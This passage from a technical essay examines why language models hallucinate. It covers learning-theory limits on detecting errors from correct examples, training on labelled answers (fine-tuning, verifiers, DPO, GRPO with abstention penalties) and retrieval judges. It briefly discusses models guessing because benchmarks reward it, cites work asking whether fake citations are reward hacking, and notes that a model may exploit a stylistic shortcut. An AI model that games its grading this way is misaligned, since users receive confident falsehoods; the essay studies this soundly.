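Half of the first result is unsurprising, since a detector that can identify the true world only needs to compare the model's statements with it, checking a few more each round. The other half is that a working detector would be enough to identify the true world. A learner could go through a list of candidate worlds and run the detector on each as if it were a model. The examples eventually rule out any world that leaves out a true statement, and the detector eventually flags any world that contains a false one. The learner picks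 the first world on the list that passes both tests, and after some point this is always the true one. The detector would therefore have to supply information that correct examples lack.

(Karbasi and colleagues illustrate their model with the multiples and remark that no detector exists for that collection. This is a slip, since the multiples are identifiable, but the theorem does not depend on it.)

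### A proof with whole numbers

The chain of number sets gives a complete proof of a small case. The number n stands for the statement "entry n is accurate" in a travel guide with infinitely many entries. The guide may be accurate up to some entry m and wrong after that, so that the true statements are {1, …, m}, or it may be accurate throughout, so that every positive whole number is a true statement. The model under test outputs every number, which amounts to claiming that the whole guide is accurate.

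An adversary, an imaginary opponent who chooses the examples, can defeat any detector as follows:

1. The adversary shows the number 1 again and again. So far, the truth could be {1}, in which case the model errs. A detector that works must therefore output "errs" at some point.
2. As soon as it does, the adversary switches to showing 2 again and again. The truth could now be {1, 2}, and the model would still be wrong about everything from 3 onwards. The detector must output "errs" again.
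3. The adversary then moves on to 3, 4 and so on, each time waiting for another "errs".

The detector fails whether or not it ever stops outputting "errs". If it stops, the adversary stays on the current number n forever, so the true set is {1, …, n} and the detector misses that the model errs. If it never stops, every number eventually appears, so the true set is all whole numbers and the detector has output "errs" infinitely often for a model that has made no errors.

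A cleverer rule for reading the examples would not help, because Gold's theorem applies to every possible learner, including those that treat an example's absence as evidence. If a detector treats a number as false after 1,000 examples without it, the adversary waits for 1,000 examples before moving on. Johnson makes the same point about proposals that children learn from the absence of sentences they expected to hear.

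Labels remove the problem because every number now eventually appears, marked true or false. The detector outputs "no error" until it sees a number marked false, and "errs" from then on. The model outputs every number, so any number marked false is one of its errors. If the guide is accurate only up to entry 50, number 51 eventually appears marked "false", and the detector switches permanently to "errs". If the guide is accurate throughout, no number is ever marked false, and the detector is right from the start.

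### Producing true statements is easier

A model trained only on correct examples need not keep making errors. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) changes the task in Gold's game so that the learner only has to output a member of the secret set that it has not yet seen, rather than name the set. The paper proves that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of infinite sets, making no mistakes after some point. The sets must be infinite because otherwise the learner would run out of new members.

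A simplified version of the paper's example shows that generation can be easy where detection is impossible. For each n, one candidate contains all the integers from −n upwards, and one further candidate contains every integer. Suppose the model outputs every integer. The adversary presents 0, 1, 2 and so on as examples until the detector outputs "errs", as a correct detector eventually must, because the examples so far fit a candidate that lacks some of the model's outputs. The adversary then adds −1 and goes on counting up until the detector outputs "errs" again, then adds −2, and so on. Continued forever, the examples cover every integer, so the model makes no errors, yet the detector keeps reporting them. A generator only has to output one more than the largest example so far. That number belongs to every candidate that fits the examples, so the generator doesn't need to identify the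 right one.

The general algorithm also uses a safe strategy. It discards any candidate set that the examples contradict, then keeps each remaining set that lies inside all the remaining sets before it on the list. The kept sets are therefore nested. The true set eventually becomes one of them permanently, and every set kept after it lies inside it. The algorithm therefore outputs members of the last kept set it has found so far, searching further down the list at each step.

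The drawback is limited breadth, meaning that the generator may cover only a small part of the truth. In the number example, it never outputs anything below the numbers it has already seen, even if all negative numbers are true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm may end up covering a vanishingly small part of the true set. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that a later algorithm by Kleinberg and Wei covers at least half of the true set for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because a generator is not allowed to repeat the examples, which can make up the other half. The guarantee does not extend to every uncountable collection. The paper constructs one in which an adversary can prevent any given algorithm from ever producing a correct statement.

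A generator that covers every unseen true statement and produces no false ones is much harder to build. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for any collection that isn't identifiable, no system that writes one token at a time can achieve this from correct examples alone. Adding labelled false examples makes it possible for every countable collection. Labels therefore also help generation when the aim is a model that is both accurate and comprehensive.

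The theorem of Karbasi and colleagues, then, is about recognising errors and not about avoiding them. It doesn't predict how often a model will produce falsehoods, which is a statistical question. (Kalai and colleagues, as Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, summarises, connect those errors to the difficulty of classifying statements as valid or invalid.)

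### From the theorem to real models

Karbasi and colleagues argue that their result explains why human feedback has been so useful in training. Their theorem gives this claim some support, but less than it may seem to.

The detector in the theorem has unlimited time and computing power, and its training text contains no mistakes. Real detectors lack these advantages, and removing them does not make detection from correct examples possible. But the positive result relies on even more generous assumptions. Someone must eventually label every statement without error, and the theorem gives no limit on how long this takes. In the whole-number proof, the detector with labels doesn't generalise, and succeeds only after somebody marks one of the model's errors. Gold's learner does generalise and eventually settles on a set that classifies every item correctly, but nobody can say when. Karbasi and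 colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs, and whether detection still works when some labels are wrong.

The theorem also concerns a verdict on everything the model might output. For one fixed statement, a trivial rule that calls the statement false until it appears among the examples is right in the limit without any labels, because a true statement will eventually appear. This rule meets the formal standard but is useless in practice, since it rejects every true statement that the examples haven't yet included. Success "in the limit" is thus a poor guide to whether a detector would help someone reading a chatbot's answer today. The theorem doesn't rule out a detector that is right 95% of the time, either.

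The adversary's choice of order is also unrealistic, since nobody arranges documents to fool a detector, but assuming random order does not solve the problem. According to Kalavasis and colleagues, Angluin showed in 1988 that if a collection fails her condition, every learner still fails with probability at least one third when the examples are drawn at random from some suitably chosen distribution. Knowing how often true statements appear would help. If every true statement were known to make up at least one in a thousand examples, a detector could safely reject any statement missing from the first 100,000. Experts use this kind of knowledge when they say they would have heard of something if it were true. Johnson compares Gold's theorem to Gödel's, which shows that no calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but causes no trouble for people who use calculators. The comparison may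 be too reassuring about language models, because users do ask about obscure facts that hardly appear in the training text.

A more basic objection is that "the library did not open in 1913" is also a true statement. If the examples eventually included every true denial, they would amount to a full set of labels. Angluin's condition would also hold, because when every possible world contains either a given statement or its denial, no world can fit inside another. The learner then can't get stuck on a guess that is too large. The impossibility therefore depends on the examples leaving most denials out.

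That is a fair description of real text, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull and wings showed. However, correct examples are sometimes enough to rule out wrong answers. A library has only one opening date, so a model that knows this and learns the date can reject all others. This doesn't work for open-ended questions. A list of a drug's real side effects doesn't show that another one is false unless the reader knows the list is complete.

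The theorem also leaves out prompts. The model outputs statements without a user choosing the question. Karbasi and colleagues expect their results to extend to prompts but do not prove it. For generation, prompts make it harder to stick to statements that are sure to be correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that, without prompts, a fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee correct output from then on if the list of candidates is finite. With prompts, no fixed number is enough, even for two candidates. Suppose the two agree about town halls and differ about libraries. The examples might all concern town halls, and then the first question might be about a library. Generation still succeeds in the limit if the prompts meet certain conditions, but the user may have to wait for an example about libraries.

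A narrower conclusion still holds despite these objections. Accurate text usually doesn't show which other claims are false, so a learner needs another source for that information, such as labels or background knowledge about how the world works and how often people report true things. A strong model already has much of this knowledge, so the theorem doesn't prove that it needs labels to recognise any particular error.

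### What follows for retrieval

In the theorem's terms, a true document in a retrieval collection is a correct example. Adding the whole council archive would give the library system many more correct dates. If the system already trusted the archive over the travel guide, it could then reject the guide's date for any building in the archive. It still couldn't confirm or refute the guide's claims about buildings that the archive doesn't mention.

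A false document is a labelled false example only if something marks it as false. Otherwise it looks just like a correct example, and even one can prevent a learner from working out which statement is false. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) considers worlds in which every statement is true except one. If all the examples are correct, a learner can find the exception by always guessing the earliest statement on a master list that hasn't yet appeared among the examples. But if the examples might include a single unmarked false one, the exception can appear along with every true statement. The same stream of examples then fits every one of these worlds, so no learner can tell them apart.

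Passages that contradict each other provide a little more information. Li and colleagues study a learner that sees pairs of statements and knows that exactly one of each pair is true, but not which. A reader who finds 1931 in the archive and 1913 in the travel guide is in much the same position, if one of the dates must be right. However many buildings the two sources disagree about in this way, the disagreements alone will not show which source is right, just as agreement alone could not distinguish mostly right sources from mostly wrong ones.

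Pairs of conflicting statements can also be more informative than single statements. In the worlds with only one false statement, every pair must include it, so it soon stands out as the one that conflicts with everything else. Methods that estimate source reliability from agreement use a similar pattern, and they also depend on an assumption about how errors are distributed.

These theorems apply whether labels enter through the context or the weights, so they support using labels but do not favour training over retrieval. But a fact-check in the context settles only the claim it covers, and most questions concern claims that nobody has checked. To judge those, a model has to generalise from labels on other claims. The theorems guarantee that this will work once there are enough labels, but how many are needed is unknown.

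## How labelled answers are turned into training

The common ways of training on labelled answers differ mainly in what they do with the incorrect ones. Imitation discards them, and verifier training teaches a model to recognise them. Preference training pairs each one with a correct answer, and reinforcement learning makes the model's own wrong answers less likely.

### Imitating correct answers

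The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce a correct answer. In the Harrow Street library example, this is the step described earlier, which makes "1931" more probable.

The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so raising the probability of "1931" lowers the total probability of the others. If each answer has a single score that determines its probability, a training step lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its current probability. The score of "1913" therefore falls most if the model currently favours that answer, but only because it is probable. The score of "I don't know" falls too. Nothing in the procedure marks "1913" as false, which is a limitation of correct examples described in learning theory.

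A developer can use labels as a filter by sampling several answers from the model, keeping those marked correct and training on them. The label on a wrong answer keeps it out of the training data, so the model isn't trained to imitate it, but the label has no further effect.

Imitation can also teach a model to guess. If the weights hold nothing about the library, an example that answers "1931" also teaches the model to name a specific year for an obscure building. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite work by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new facts lowered hallucination rates at first and raised them later. One remedy is to make "I don't know" the target for questions the model gets wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such examples can help a model decline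 more of the questions it should, if developers use them carefully.

### Scoring candidates with a verifier

A verifier is a separate model that estimates the probability v that an answer is correct. It learns from answers labelled correct, with a loss of −log v, and from answers labelled incorrect, with a loss of −log(1 − v). The original model then generates many candidate answers, and the system returns the one with the highest v. GopherCite similarly used a reward model, trained on human ratings, whose score determined whether the system answered or declined.

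Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues applied this to school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). They labelled sampled solutions by whether the final answer was right and trained a verifier on them. With a verifier, a model with 6 billion weights did slightly better than a fine-tuned model with 175 billion.

The verifier leaves the answering model unchanged, so it can only choose among the candidates it receives. If the model answers "1931" 5% of the time, 64 samples will include that answer with a probability of about 96%, but the verifier must still identify it as correct. Unlike a mathematical solution, a bare year has no steps to check, so a verifier whose training data didn't mention the library can't distinguish 1931 from 1913 unless it is also given the passages.

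### Preference training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the answering model itself. Each example contains a question x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, here "1931" and "1913". The loss is

L = −log σ( β · [ log( p_θ(y⁺ | x) / p_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_θ(y⁻ | x) / p_ref(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The constant β, often about 0.1, controls how close the model stays to the copy. At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the bracketed term is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making "1931" more probable relative to "1913" than it is in the copy.

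In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues used DPO to reduce factual errors. They sampled several responses to each prompt, scored them automatically for accuracy, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair. One version checked claims against Wikipedia, and another relied on the model's own confidence. At best, the trained models made 58% fewer errors per claim in biographies and 40% fewer in answers to medical questions than the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. Llama 2 is now old, but the experiment showed that preference pairs can be used to train directly for factual accuracy.

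Later work found that preference training can also make a model less accurate when the preferences reward something other than accuracy. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues found that standard alignment training can encourage hallucination, partly because it often rewards longer and more detailed responses, which contain more claims that could be false. To counter this, they added preference pairs based on factual accuracy.

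Another problem is that the loss depends only on how the two answers compare, so it can fall even when the correct answer becomes less likely. Suppose the correct answer, "1931", drops from a probability of 0.10 to 0.05 while the incorrect "1913" drops from 0.40 to 0.04. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, perhaps "1921". Razin, Malladi and colleagues demonstrated such shifts in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" sharply raised the probability of "Yes".

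### Reinforcement learning on the library question

In DPO's usual form, the pairs are fixed before training starts. Reinforcement learning scores new answers throughout training, so it can act on whatever mistakes the model makes at the time. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, write the standardised score of answer i as

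A_i = (R_i − R̄) / σ_R,

where R_i is the answer's reward, R̄ is the average reward in the group, and σ_R is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely.

Suppose the model answers the library question four times, with "1913", "1913", "1931" and "I don't know". If a correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct answer, "1931", gets a score of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.73, and each of the other three gets about −0.58. Training therefore discourages "I don't know" as much as the wrong year.

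Now suppose a wrong answer costs 3 points and abstaining earns 0. The rewards are −3, −3, 1 and 0, the average is −1.25 and the standard deviation is about 1.79. "I don't know" now gets 1.25/1.79, or 0.70. The same calculation for other penalties gives:

| Reward for a wrong answer | Score of each "1913" | Score of "1931" | Score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 | −0.90 | 1.51 | 0.30 |
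| −3 | −0.98 | 1.26 | 0.70 |
| −9 | −1.00 | 1.10 | 0.89 |

With any of these penalties, "1931" still scores highest. If this question appears often enough in training, the model may memorise the date without learning when to abstain on other questions.

Groups with no correct answer are more useful for learning to abstain when errors are penalized. Suppose the model answers "1913" three times and "I don't know" once. The right-or-wrong reward is 0 for all four answers, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. With a penalty for errors, "I don't know" scores 1.73 and each "1913" scores −0.58. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore teach the model to guess on questions where guesses sometimes succeed, and don't discourage guessing on questions where guesses always fail.

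### Why accurate text still produces errors

The library model was already guessing before this training began. Kalai and colleagues explain why by linking the errors a model generates to a classification task they call "Is-It-Valid". They divide a collection of plausible statements into a set V of valid ones, which includes "I don't know", and a set E of errors. The training text contains only valid statements, and each statement x appears with probability p(x).

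The Is-It-Valid task is a quiz. Half of its items come from the training distribution p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The learner must say which items are valid. Any language model can take the quiz, because it assigns a probability p̂(x) to each statement. It calls a statement valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. For every such model,

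err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

On the left, err is the probability that the model generates an error. On the right, err_iiv is the share of quiz items it gets wrong. The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, meaning a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in its training distribution. It is the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p assign to the statements the model classifies as valid.

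The proof covers the two kinds of mistake a model can make on the quiz. The first is calling a false statement valid. Each such statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The second is calling true statements false because the model gives each of them too little probability. If these statements make up a share m of the training distribution, they add m/2 to the model's error rate on the quiz. A calibrated model also gives a total probability of m to all the statements it calls false. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are no more than |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, and errors account for the rest.

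A birthday shows how the terms behave. Suppose the training distribution always gives one person's true birthday, but the sample the model learned from never mentioned it. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the true date and "I don't know". A model with no information spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model calls every date false. It gets the random errors right and the true date wrong every time, which makes err_iiv one half. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero, and the bound is

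err ≥ 2 · ½ − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 99.5%.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors. It still fails to recognise the true date, so err_iiv is again one half. But it is badly calibrated, because it puts all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives. This makes δ equal to 1 and the right-hand side negative, so the bound no longer requires the model to make any errors.

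Pretraining discourages miscalibration, because its loss is lower when the model's probabilities match the text. If δ, the measure of miscalibration, is not zero, a simple rescaling of those probabilities lowers the loss. Later training can make the model less calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. They conclude that errors of this kind are inevitable only in pretrained models, since a system that looked up a fixed list of answers and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

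### Facts that appear once

Some birthdays appear in the training text, so the error rate over a whole population depends on how many are missing. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, estimate this from the share of training facts that appear exactly once, using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

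Kalai and colleagues extend the result to questions and abstentions. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to give false birthdays at least 20% of the time. The full theorem guarantees less, because it subtracts 2/364, the model's miscalibration δ, and a sampling error term, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, the guaranteed error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with a hundred million. They also show that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be much higher.

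The theorem applies to facts that follow no pattern. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, because each one appears many times in the training data. But they invent book and article titles, even though most publications are mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that limitations of the model may cause this.

Within the same framework, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove that a model that doesn't abstain generally can't avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They define a model's innovation as the probability it gives to statements outside its training data. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and true ones are rare, a model that innovates will almost certainly hallucinate, calibrated or not. More training data alone does not remove the problem. The assumption of equal likelihood suits birthdays but not sums, where a model can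 work out which unseen statements are true.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Labelled training could teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to train models this way, because most prominent tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing earns q points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher whenever q is above zero. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

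Retrieval does not change this calculation. If the search finds only the library's opening hours, any plausible year still has some chance of being right, so a model graded this way should name one. Retrieval makes such cases rarer, but OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that some questions will remain unanswerable however well a system searches.

The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), includes a comparison on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

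| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no scoring rule stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told that only correct answers count | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that only correct answers count | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With no scoring rule stated, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the instructions to both models stated that there was no penalty for wrong answers, GPT-5-mini guessed too and became the more accurate model. Its extra answers added 5.8 percentage points of correct answers and 55.9 of wrong ones, so only about 9% of them were right, and most of its earlier abstentions had avoided errors.

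The argument about incentives is plausible but hard to test, because developers can train a model with a different scoring rule from the one a leaderboard uses. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes of hallucination but don't separate them experimentally. The GPT-5-mini result shows that the same model can guess or abstain depending on the stated rule, without any change to its weights, but not how much past grading contributed to guessing by models like o4-mini.

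### Choosing a penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), and stating this rule in the question. A model that is right with probability q then expects

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is positive exactly when q is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which the model should answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1, and at t = 0.9 it is 9. At t = 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, the penalty in the library calculation. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for this case, which is a slip, and the 2026 version gives 3.) Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have also taken points off for wrong answers.

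The 2026 version mostly uses an equivalent rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. GRPO standardises the rewards, which removes differences in scale and starting point, so the two rules produce identical scores. Rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 0.75 for the four library answers would again give scores of −0.98, −0.98, 1.26 and 0.70.

Kalai and colleagues tested how the scoring rule affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. With the safeguard, a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When no rule was stated, the safeguard reduced Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on SimpleQA from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. When the stated rule included a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55. When the stated rule had no penalty, the safeguard chose the better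 of the two answers instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose slightly. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

Stating the penalty did not make the models cautious enough. All four abstained more as it rose, but without the safeguard they scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, worse than if they had never answered. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) helps explain this. The confidence that models reported stayed about the same as the penalty increased and remained a useful guide to which answers were right, but the models often failed to abstain when that confidence called for it. Labelled training could help because the models already have much of the information they need and only have to act on it.

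### Training models to abstain

Some experiments have given abstention its own reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, especially in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a more extreme rule for short questions, which checks answers against retrieved documents and gives 1 point for either a correct answer or an abstention. After this training, the model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test that includes many obscure subjects. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. Of all the questions, it answered about 18% correctly, somewhat fewer than before, and about 27% incorrectly, down from roughly three-quarters. A model could get the maximum reward under this rule by always abstaining, so something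 else in the training must have kept Qwen3-8B answering.

A model can also abstain too often. *CalibraRL* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning with retrieval, examines questions that a model declined on some attempts and answered on others. When it did answer, it was right more than half the time on some of these questions, and nearly always on a few. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should abstain on a question it has a 60% chance of getting right, but not on one with a 95% chance. The paper also reports many wrong answers to which the model gave a confidence above 0.8. A reward based only on correctness gives these the same score as hesitant errors, although they are more likely to mislead a user who relies on the model's confidence.

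A fixed penalty trains one level of caution into the weights, but a hospital and a pub quiz need different levels. For this reason, He and colleagues tried to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. Wu and colleagues had earlier tried this using GRPO with a penalty of t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, but their model ignored the threshold.

The formula for the standardised score explains much of this failure. In a group with only two different rewards, if a fraction ρ of the answers gets the higher reward, each of those answers scores √((1 − ρ)/ρ), whatever the rewards are. Three answers of "1913" and one "I don't know" score −0.58 and 1.73 whether the penalty for an error is 1 point or 9. The size of the penalty affects the scores only in a group with correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, like the library group. He and colleagues found that such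 groups were rare and became rarer during training.

He and colleagues solve this by subtracting the average but not dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with three wrong answers, "I don't know" then scores 0.75 when the penalty for an error is 1 point and 6.75 when it is 9. However, the penalty grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1, so a few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. They therefore multiply all the rewards at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, which shrinks the rewards without changing when answering is better than saying "I don't know". They raise b gradually from 0 to 1 so that the penalties are strong early in training and the steps are stable later.

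They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold stated in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from about 68% to 81%. The three other training methods they compared showed almost no change. The model still overestimated how often it was right, since 81% is below the 90% that the prompt asked for.

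### What a label on one answer teaches about others

Kalai and Vempala distinguish systematic facts, which follow rules, from arbitrary ones, which don't. A model trained on labelled sums can learn the rules of arithmetic and answer sums it has never seen. Birthdays follow no such rule, so after training on 10,000 correctly labelled birthdays, a model with no other information still has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing an unrelated person's birthday.

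This limit applies even to a perfect training method with perfect labels. In Kalai and colleagues' Is-It-Valid task, the learner has both valid statements and errors, all labelled, but it still can't classify a birthday that is missing from its examples. More labels help only if they cover the person in question, which requires someone to have already looked up that person's birthday.

Labelled training therefore can't replace retrieval for arbitrary facts that the weights do not hold, or for events after training ends, which no earlier label could have covered. Kalai and Vempala also see a case for consulting a database containing only facts from the model's training text, because a model with limited capacity may fail to reproduce facts it has seen repeatedly.

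Labels can still improve answers about people and buildings that no labelled example mentions, depending on what the model learns from the labels. Training on the library question alone, with "1931" marked correct, teaches the model to give that date without retrieval, but won't help it answer questions about the town hall.

Training on many questions, with a penalty for errors, can teach a model to recognize when it doesn't know an answer. This carries over to new questions if the model has some internal sign of uncertainty that works the same way for all of them. At a penalty of 3 points, guessing an unfamiliar birthday would earn about −2.99 points on average, so the trained model should abstain instead of inventing a date, though it still doesn't know the correct one.

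A model can also learn to judge evidence, but its training examples must include passages. When the three library passages are in the context, a reward for "1931" reinforces whatever way of reading them led to that year. From examples about many buildings, the model could learn that archives are usually right about dates, or that a blog repeating a travel guide adds little evidence. It could then apply this to a building that wasn't in its training data, as long as retrieval supplies the passages.

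A model that judges evidence well is also better able to judge when to abstain. In the library example, the odds were 4 to 1 for 1931 with a reliable archive and two weaker, independent sources, so the model can be 80% confident, which is above the 75% threshold, and should answer. With three equally weak sources, the odds were 3 to 2 for 1913, so the model can be only 60% confident and should say "I don't know". A model trained without passages may learn to be cautious in general, but it doesn't practise distinguishing these two cases.

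## Training a model to judge the passages it retrieves

Researchers have combined retrieved passages and labels in the same training examples. The label can apply to a passage, the answer, each sentence of the answer, or the outcome of a whole search, and what the model learns depends largely on which of these is labelled.

### Labels on passages

Self-RAG (Asai et al., 2023) trains a model to generate special tokens along with its answer. These tokens determine when the model retrieves passages and record its assessment of each one. Corrective RAG (Yan et al., 2024) leaves the answering model unchanged and adds a small separate model to judge the retrieved passages.

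The judge takes the question and one passage and gives a score between −1 and 1. On PopQA, the test with many obscure subjects, the verdict is "Correct" if at least one passage scores above 0.59, and the system keeps the most relevant parts of the retrieved passages. If every passage scores below −0.99, the verdict is "Incorrect", and the system discards them all and searches the web. In all other cases, the verdict is "Ambiguous", and the system combines the passages with results from a web search.

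"Correct" is a misleading name for this verdict, because the score measures relevance rather than accuracy. A model that judged relevance perfectly would still accept both the archive's and the travel guide's sentences about the Harrow Street library.

The judge may not measure relevance well. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, rebuilt the system with the original judge and a different answering model. The new version answered 54.4% of 1,385 PopQA questions correctly, compared with 54.9% for the original and 51.4% for ordinary RAG. Yalavarthi then estimated how much each word contributed to the judge's score in nine cases. For "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", the word "Henry" raised the score when the passage was Feilden's Wikipedia article and lowered it when the passage was about mitochondria.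 The judge seemed mainly to check whether the names matched. Nine cases is a small sample, but a judge that works this way would pass nearly any page that names the library.

The verdicts still partly predicted whether answers would be right. Answers were right 78.1% of the time after "Correct", 19.3% after "Ambiguous" and 36.1% after "Incorrect", where the model had to rely on its weights. The system got only 5% of 40 questions about people's religion right, although "Correct" was the most common verdict. The passages were probably about the right person but didn't mention religion. On a set of school science questions, which rarely name a person, the judge rated 88.3% "Ambiguous".

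### Correct answers to false passages

In *RbFT*, Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) also label passages, but one of their labels, "contains incorrect information", is about truth. They could apply it without checking facts because they had produced the false passages themselves.

A small Llama model took a question, its correct answer and the retrieved passages, and wrote a misleading wrong answer of the same type, such as a different year. It then rewrote every passage to fit the wrong answer. Other training passages were merely unhelpful, taken from far down the search results or picked at random. Two models, each with 3 billion weights, trained on two tasks. The first was to label each passage as helpful, only loosely related, irrelevant or containing incorrect information. The second was to answer the question correctly despite any misleading or unhelpful passages.

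The table shows how often the answers exactly matched the reference answer, averaged over three question sets.

| Passages in the context | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 43.8% | 48.4% | 41.8% | 45.4% |
| Each passage false with probability 0.4 | 32.8% | 44.2% | 30.4% | 40.4% |
| All passages false | 9.0% | 33.8% | 8.9% | 25.1% |
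| No passages | 26.5% | – | 20.8% | – |

With five false passages, the trained models did better than the untrained ones did with none. This is odd because the rewriting was supposed to remove the correct answer from every passage. Training on thousands of short answers may have helped partly by teaching the models the expected format, which matters a lot when only an exact match counts. The published results don't include the trained models with no passages, which would be the natural comparison.

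The false passages also contained useful clues. One question concerns the Canadian city where the group that took over Roden Brothers in 1953 had its headquarters. The correct answer is Montreal. According to the "false" passages, Roden Brothers was founded in Toronto and Henry Birks and Sons took it over, but they don't include where Birks was based. The untrained model answered "Toronto". The trained model answered "Montreal", presumably by using information about Birks that wasn't in the passages. This is an improvement in reading, but it didn't require the model to reject a false claim.

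The experiment can't show whether the models learned to weigh evidence or to spot text that a small Llama model had rewritten. The true passages came straight from Wikipedia, while the false ones had all been rewritten using the same prompt, which asked for fluent and concise text. A model could do well by distrusting anything in that style. This shortcut would also have worked on the test passages, which had the same kinds of defect and came from the same question sets, but it shouldn't be expected to help with human-written text such as a travel guide. A simple control would be to have the Llama model rewrite the true passages too, without changing their facts.

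Some evidence suggests that recognising bad passages is not enough. When all the passages were false, the Llama model scored 22.7% after training on labelling passages and ordinary question answering, 30.3% after training only on answering despite false passages, and 33.8% after training on both labelling passages and answering despite false ones.

The second task also has a drawback that doesn't show up in the scores. If only the travel guide and the blog are in the context, training the model to answer "1931" encourages it to memorise the date or guess, because "I don't know" is never the target.

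### Rewarding the outcome of a search

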